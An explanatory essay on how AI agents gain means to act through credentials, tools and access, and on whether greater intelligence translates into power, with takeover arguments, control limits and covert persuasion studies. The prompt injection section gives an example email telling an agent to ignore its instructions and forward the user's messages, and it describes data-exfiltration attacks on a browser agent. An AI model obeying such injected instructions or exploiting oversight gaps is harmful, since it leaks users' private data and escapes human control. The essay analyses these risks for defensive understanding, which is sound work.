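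Missing credentials often stop an agent that has enough skill for the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access. Its developers would want it to ask in those cases.

Money is unusual because it can buy most of the other means of acting, though not always cheaply. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete on cost for only 0.3% of them. A model that designs a new chemical still needs a laboratory, although a better model might need fewer experiments.

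An AI model can achieve more by working with other AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and used $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have had a tenth of those hours, so the comparison doesn't show that each agent was better than a person. It also doesn't show how far one agent would have got alone.

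### The same model with better tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe a scaffold called Tree of Thoughts, in which one copy of a model proposes several next steps, another judges them, and the search continues from the most promising. Shunyu Yao and colleagues designed the scaffold and tested it in 2023 with GPT-4 on puzzles that require making 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 74% with the scaffold.

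Few tasks would show such a large gain, because the puzzle suits a method that tries many steps and abandons bad ones. The scaffold also used more computation. It made GPT-4 better at something the model could already attempt but, unlike a payment tool, didn't give it a new way to affect the world.

How much an AI system gains from tools and scaffolds depends on the model's own ability. Sharkey and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolds, and that slightly more capable ones might gain far more from them. The later spread of programming agents fits that prediction. If the prediction is right, an increase in capability can be more dangerous in a system that already has many tools than in one that has none.

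Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical period stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom. More ambitious tasks and improvements to the product could also explain some of it.

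### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's last ten messages to the attacker. If the agent obeys, the result depends on its access:

| Can it read private messages? | Can it send data out? | Worst likely result |
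|---|---|---|
| No | No | A misleading answer to the user |
| Yes | No | Private details in an answer that only the user sees |
| No | Yes | Spam or fraud in the user's name |
| Yes | Yes | The attacker receives the private messages |

Each permission may be reasonable on its own, so a company that grants them one at a time may not notice that they are dangerous together. The company can reduce the danger by requiring the user's approval for emails to new addresses. But an agent can also leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it, because whoever runs the website can read the address.

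According to Stein, criminals have used these attacks to make agents leak sensitive information and transfer cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers found Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, vulnerable to several such attacks. In one, text on a malicious web page could act as a command. Another used web addresses to extract data from services connected to the browser.

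GPT-5.5 followed irrelevant instructions in tests by Mavali and colleagues, which suggests that better models don't automatically solve the problem. Even if an agent resists 99% of attacks, at least one of 100 independent attempts will probably succeed. Restricting which pages the agent reads reduces the number of attempts, and restricting its tools limits the damage when one succeeds.

### How much access agents have

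Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. "Action" tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance, while the rest only read data or help with reasoning. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Tools that give access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of those published but 45% of use.

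Stein measured use by counting downloads, which were available for about a fifth of the servers. Download counts don't measure how often agents used a tool, and some people may have installed one only to try it. Software tools accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the data are good evidence that programmers are giving agents more power to act, but weaker evidence about hospitals or banks. Stein found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions, although most action tools support work with more moderate consequences, such as editing files.

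Staufer and colleagues looked at finished products. They examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025:

| Control | Agents |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| No documented way to stop it, despite autonomous operation | 4 of 30 |
| Documented isolation from the rest of the computer or network | 9 of 30 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 of 30 |

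Some of the companies may have safeguards that they don't describe in public. Approval policies varied. Agents that work through typed commands generally asked before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. Comet didn't ask for approval after the user gave it a task. Some business agents start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, and work without human involvement.

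Anthropic's study of autonomy is more reassuring. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that Claude took through tools in other companies' software. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and a single bank transfer can matter more than thousands of file edits. Claude also classified the actions itself, and often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. People had some involvement in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

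As users gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. New Claude Code users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its periods of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some advance approval with watching the agent work and stepping in. A user who steps in late can still fix a mistake in a draft but can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

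A system's reach also depends on how many people and organisations use it, and Sharkey and colleagues count this among the system's means. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A fault in one model could therefore appear in many products at once, even if each product had only modest permissions.

### Whether limiting access is enough

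Limiting a system's access can work even when nobody knows its goals, which is an advantage over trying to give it good ones. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whether by malice or by mistake. Stix and colleagues recommend the established security principle of "least privilege", giving a system only the permissions its task requires. They also advise organisations to consider every action a tool makes possible, not just the intended one. A tool for running code, for example, may let the system do almost anything the computer's user can do. Sharkey and colleagues propose that auditors review any plan to expand a system's access.

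An agent needs some access to do useful work, which limits how strict these restrictions can be. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, can pay the wrong one. The company can remove most of the danger by restricting it to known suppliers and small amounts, but each restriction also blocks some legitimate payments. Competitors that accept more risk may therefore get more work done.

Asking a person to approve each action avoids some of those blocks but takes time. In an Anthropic study of its own staff, interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply (cited in Fortin, 2026, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*). If those waits disappeared and nothing else changed, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time, a saving that few companies will ignore.

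Approval may also protect less than it seems to. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%. If their mistakes were independent, using both would still miss about 9.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the automated check alone, so human approval would add little. The figures concern a programming tool that asks for permission often, and people might pay more attention to a rare request to transfer $50,000. Still, the figures support using limits that software enforces in advance rather than a long series of permission requests.

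Another difficulty is that people act on the answers of systems that have no tools. When a programmer runs code from a chatbot, the code gets the programmer's access to files and networks. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time.

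The trial concerned questions on which experts could reasonably disagree, so it doesn't show that analysts would follow plainly harmful advice. But experts could also reasonably disagree about many important decisions, such as which supplier to trust or which result to publish. Removing an agent's authority to make payments gives little protection if the person who keeps that authority nearly always follows the agent's recommendations.

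Limits on access are least reliable for the most capable systems, which may be able to gain access that nobody meant to give them.

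## Whether intelligence brings power in the world

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that a sufficiently intelligent system could end up with power over humanity by using access nobody meant to give it to gain more access. Power here means the ability to bring about large changes in the world despite obstacles. Critics reply that intelligence is only one source of power, and that people and institutions control many of the others.

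### The argument from human dominance

Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than leopards, but they have far more power than either. Chace, in *The road to superintelligence*, attributes this to intelligence, and points out that there are more than eight billion people and fewer than half a million chimpanzees. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that humanity's fate could depend in the same way on a machine much more intelligent than people. In outline:

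1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. An AI system could be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above other animals.
3. Such a system could therefore dominate humans.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Power of Intelligence*, imagines somebody watching life on Earth five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells and venom, and the ancestors of humans had soft fingers. The observer would have thought it absurd that the descendants of these human ancestors could work steel or alter DNA, since they had no tools for either. Humans gained these abilities by using each tool to make better ones. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who think an AI connected to the internet could do nothing interesting until somebody built it a robot body.

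Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that charisma, guns and money are alternatives to intelligence. Charisma comes from the brain, people invented guns, and money works because people believe in it. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can produce other kinds of power, given time. But the most intelligent party doesn't necessarily have the most power at any given moment, since a robber with a gun can still take a professor's wallet.

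### Humans before farming

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman questions whether intelligence brings power. He argues that humans were as intelligent as they are now for hundreds of thousands of years without being more powerful than chimpanzees. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for about 12,000 of those years, or 4%. Chapman attributes the later growth in human power to cultural evolution, in which people pass on techniques and improve them over many generations. Improvements in people's brains almost certainly didn't cause the Industrial Revolution.

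Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. They had fire and spears, and by about 50,000 years ago some had crossed the sea to Australia. Chimpanzees had just as long to develop a culture and accumulated very little. Intelligence probably let humans build on one another's discoveries, and the accumulated discoveries then provided most of their power.

If so, a brilliant mind starting from nothing would achieve little. But a language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it would not need 300,000 years to catch up. It might still lack practical knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to keep a particular factory running.

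### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The second step assumes that intelligence can be compared between very different minds. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not well defined, especially between species, and cannot be measured on one scale. A post on Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, similarly criticizes Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line that runs from small animals up to geniuses and beyond.

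AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the blogger Scott Alexander and others, borrows a joke from a paper on why no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, so it is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. But the choice of measure hardly matters when the gap is as wide as the one between a person and a jumbo jet.

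The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that gains in it may not always bring gains in power. But it says there is no reason why AI should stop improving close to the human range. This seems right, since evolution did not select for the best possible mathematicians or programmers.

A jumbo jet, however, is taller, longer and heavier than a person, while AI systems have much more uneven advantages. For example, GPT-6 Astra excelled at simulated hacking but fell short of human researchers in Epoch AI's test. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assumptions about performance on other types.

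The argument therefore depends on which abilities improve. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes Joseph Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring significant power at an advanced level, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith's argument requires AI to outperform the best humans on some set of such tasks, so an AI with weaknesses elsewhere could still be dangerous.

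### Physicists and presidents

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The person he was talking to asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power.

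Patel then considers a narrower definition of intelligence, skill with abstract ideas. The most powerful people aren't the most skilled at this, and "the physicists are not running the world". He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority.

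The two definitions create a problem for the argument from human dominance. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals of every kind, the third step is almost true by definition, but better scores in programming and mathematics are weak evidence that AI is approaching that ability. If it means skill with abstract ideas, those scores are good evidence, but the third step needs a separate argument.

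Readers of the essay replied that intelligence can matter a great deal even if other things matter too. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. People also differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Height may not predict who scores most in a professional basketball team, but a team of ten-year-olds would still lose to the professionals. Patel's comparison of presidents with physicists therefore can't show what a much larger gap in intelligence would do.

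The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), adds that powerful people can use great intelligence by hiring physicists. This is true, but it also supports Patel's argument, because the physicists work for somebody who is worse at physics, and their skill doesn't by itself let them take over. A very intelligent AI could be in the same position as long as its employer controlled the money, the computers and the legal authority.

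### Comparing an AI with a society

Patel thinks intelligence has a stronger effect on whole societies than on individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like Trevithick and built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a nation's success. That could partly be because wealth raises IQ scores, since rich countries have better schools and health care.

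If power belongs to groups, AI may be best compared to a society. One reader, replying to Patel, describes thousands of nearly identical copies, with a physicist's grasp of theory and a politician's social sense, pursuing the same goals together. Another reader points out that AI systems can copy themselves and share what they have learned much more easily than people can.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calls this possibility "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei imagines a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies at ten times human speed, working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, would do the work of:

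1,000,000 × 10 × (168 / 40) = 42 million full-time people

That is more than the workforce of Britain. The figure holds only if there is enough separate work for all the copies and enough computing power to run them. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so with a million of them, their judgement would be less varied than that of a million people.

Corporations, democracies and religions can do far more than any individual, and the economist Glen Weyl describes them as superintelligences in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). But they are made of people, who can refuse to cooperate. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and many coups fail because they don't. A group of AI copies with the same goals might have no members who would refuse, and a human leader who commanded it would need fewer willing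 people. The comparison with human society is therefore more worrying than reassuring, although the resulting power could belong to the AI's owner.

### Returns to intelligence

More thinking doesn't always produce more results, even for a whole country of geniuses. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, where an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. His essay lists five limits:

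| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months | Find methods that don't need live animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists can't tell which of their theories is right | Speed up the building of a larger accelerator |
| Unpredictability | Three bodies that pull on one another can move chaotically | Predict only slightly further ahead |
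| Human constraints | New drugs need legally required trials | Help to improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

An invented example shows how much the outside world can slow a project down. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight waiting for experiments and trials. If AI does the thinking s times faster:

total time = 2/s + 8

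At 100 times the speed, the project takes 8.02 years, only about a fifth less. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't bring it below eight years. But if the AI also designs better experiments and needs only half as many, the total falls to about four years, with most of the reduction coming from less waiting.

Amodei expects greater intelligence to speed up progress in biology. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He also guesses that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The delay seems to have come more from lacking the idea than from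 lacking an experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic about tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could let them practise only where it was reasonably safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes partly from how much experience current AI needs. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less practice on the roads, but it would still need permission to drive.

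Other critics think Amodei either underestimates or overestimates the limits. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will slow progress more than he expects. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will remain only slightly more intelligent than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. His reason, given in a footnote, is that intelligence has diminishing returns, so using AI to build better AI will have less effect than people might imagine.

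The limits also affect some projects more than others. Amodei's human constraints slow an AI that respects the law, and he explicitly treats an AI without such scruples as a separate case. A company has to complete trials before it can sell a drug, but a thief can act without the owner's consent. Chaos, missing data and the speed of chemical reactions would still limit a criminal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says that the level of AI he described in his optimistic essay also raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

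### Institutions between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (dkalish, 2025) describes a diagram in their essay that contrasts two views. In the first, a more capable AI more or less automatically becomes more powerful, so safety depends on keeping control of the system. In the second, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, laws, incentives and organisations can control the step from capability to power.

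*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power are outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The paper says these limits "are (and should be)" external, so the argument is partly a recommendation. It also predicts that organisations will test a system on less critical work before letting it make consequential decisions.

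One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor find that organisations making high-stakes predictions about people mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be right, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of doctors.

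Hospitals may also be a poor guide to how AI could gain power, because the AI Futures Project's account depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and the leading ones already use agents internally. If those companies can build much more capable systems without waiting for anyone else, slow adoption by hospitals will not protect people for long.

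The main disagreement is whether external limits would hold against such systems. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help its developer influence officials and get past regulations. It also compares AI security with espionage, where a good password stops most criminals but not a national intelligence agency, and where the agencies themselves rely on loyal staff as well as secure computers. The success of OpenAI's models against the Zero Energy network gives this view some support, although no security team was defending the network. Success against a computer network is also poor evidence about laws and public trust, which are different kinds of obstacle.

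### From freelance work to economic power

An AI that could do paid work well might earn money, which would give it many other ways to act. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the AI's work was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

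This is strong evidence against the idea that AI progress is confined to exam questions. But a freelancer who failed on nearly three projects in five would lose most clients, unless somebody checked the work before delivery. The test also supplies the projects, while a real freelancer has to find customers, agree a price and persuade them to come back, and in most countries needs a legal identity to open a bank account. The index therefore measures one of the abilities behind economic power and leaves out the trust and authority that Patel considers more important.

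If AI does gain economic power, Patel expects it to happen through automated firms that outcompete others in the ordinary way, rather than through one AI that outwits everybody. Such firms could become very powerful without breaking any law. Their owners would have that power at first, but would keep it only if they continued to make the important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. oliviahelens objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team of person and AI. In chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to the computer's speed. oliviahelens replies that speed doesn't explain why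 the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90% accuracy, when human efforts had levelled off at around 40%.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Trust and authority depend partly on social skill, which is also a capability. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. He doubts only that training AI to write software will produce them.

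In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought humans already performed these tasks almost as well as possible, because much of what happens depends on chance.

oliviahelens cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the typical member of the public at forecasting but remained about 20% behind the best human forecasters. It projected that the models would catch up by mid-2027. Even that might not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it was about teams of trained people with simple tools, and they expect better AI to improve human forecasters too.

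In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results suggest that AI's social skills have not lagged far behind its technical skills, at least in conversations of this kind.

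The donations don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In an earlier experiment, people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests may reveal little about persuading somebody to do something dangerous. oliviahelens considers the prediction already wrong and mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths are a serious concern, but they don't show whether AI is better than a trained person at persuading people to harm themselves.

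Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

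One likely reason is that the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and then avoid being obvious. An AI trying to change minds unnoticed would therefore face a trade-off between secrecy and effect. A shift of 1 point could still matter, since it would be a million people in a population of 100 million. But the experiment concerned opinions about one policy, and opponents can reply to a campaign they can see, perhaps with equally persuasive AI. Persuasive conversation alone would not be enough to win lasting authority over a company or a government.

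### Power that people hand over

An AI can gain power without a struggle if people hand it their decisions. *Human empowerment in an AI society* counts humans as disempowered whenever they lose influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future direction of the systems they live in, whether or not anyone intended it. Even sceptics of superintelligence expect some of this. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan seems to think AI will take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook.

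In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making power humans should hand to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

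Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

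Some employees' views are not company policy. Amodei's distinction is also reasonable, since a passenger who lets a computer steer still chooses where to go and can get out. But all of these companies, including the ones whose leaders spoke up for human control, sell systems that make decisions for people, so their statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep.

The distinction is also harder to apply when one system does the same task for many people. A bank can give an AI the task of approving mortgages while its directors keep the right to overrule any decision. If every large bank did this with the same model, that model would largely determine who could buy a home, without anyone having voted to give it this power and without it needing to seek it. The directors could still intervene, but they might seldom do so, like the analysts who usually went with their AI agent's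 choice.
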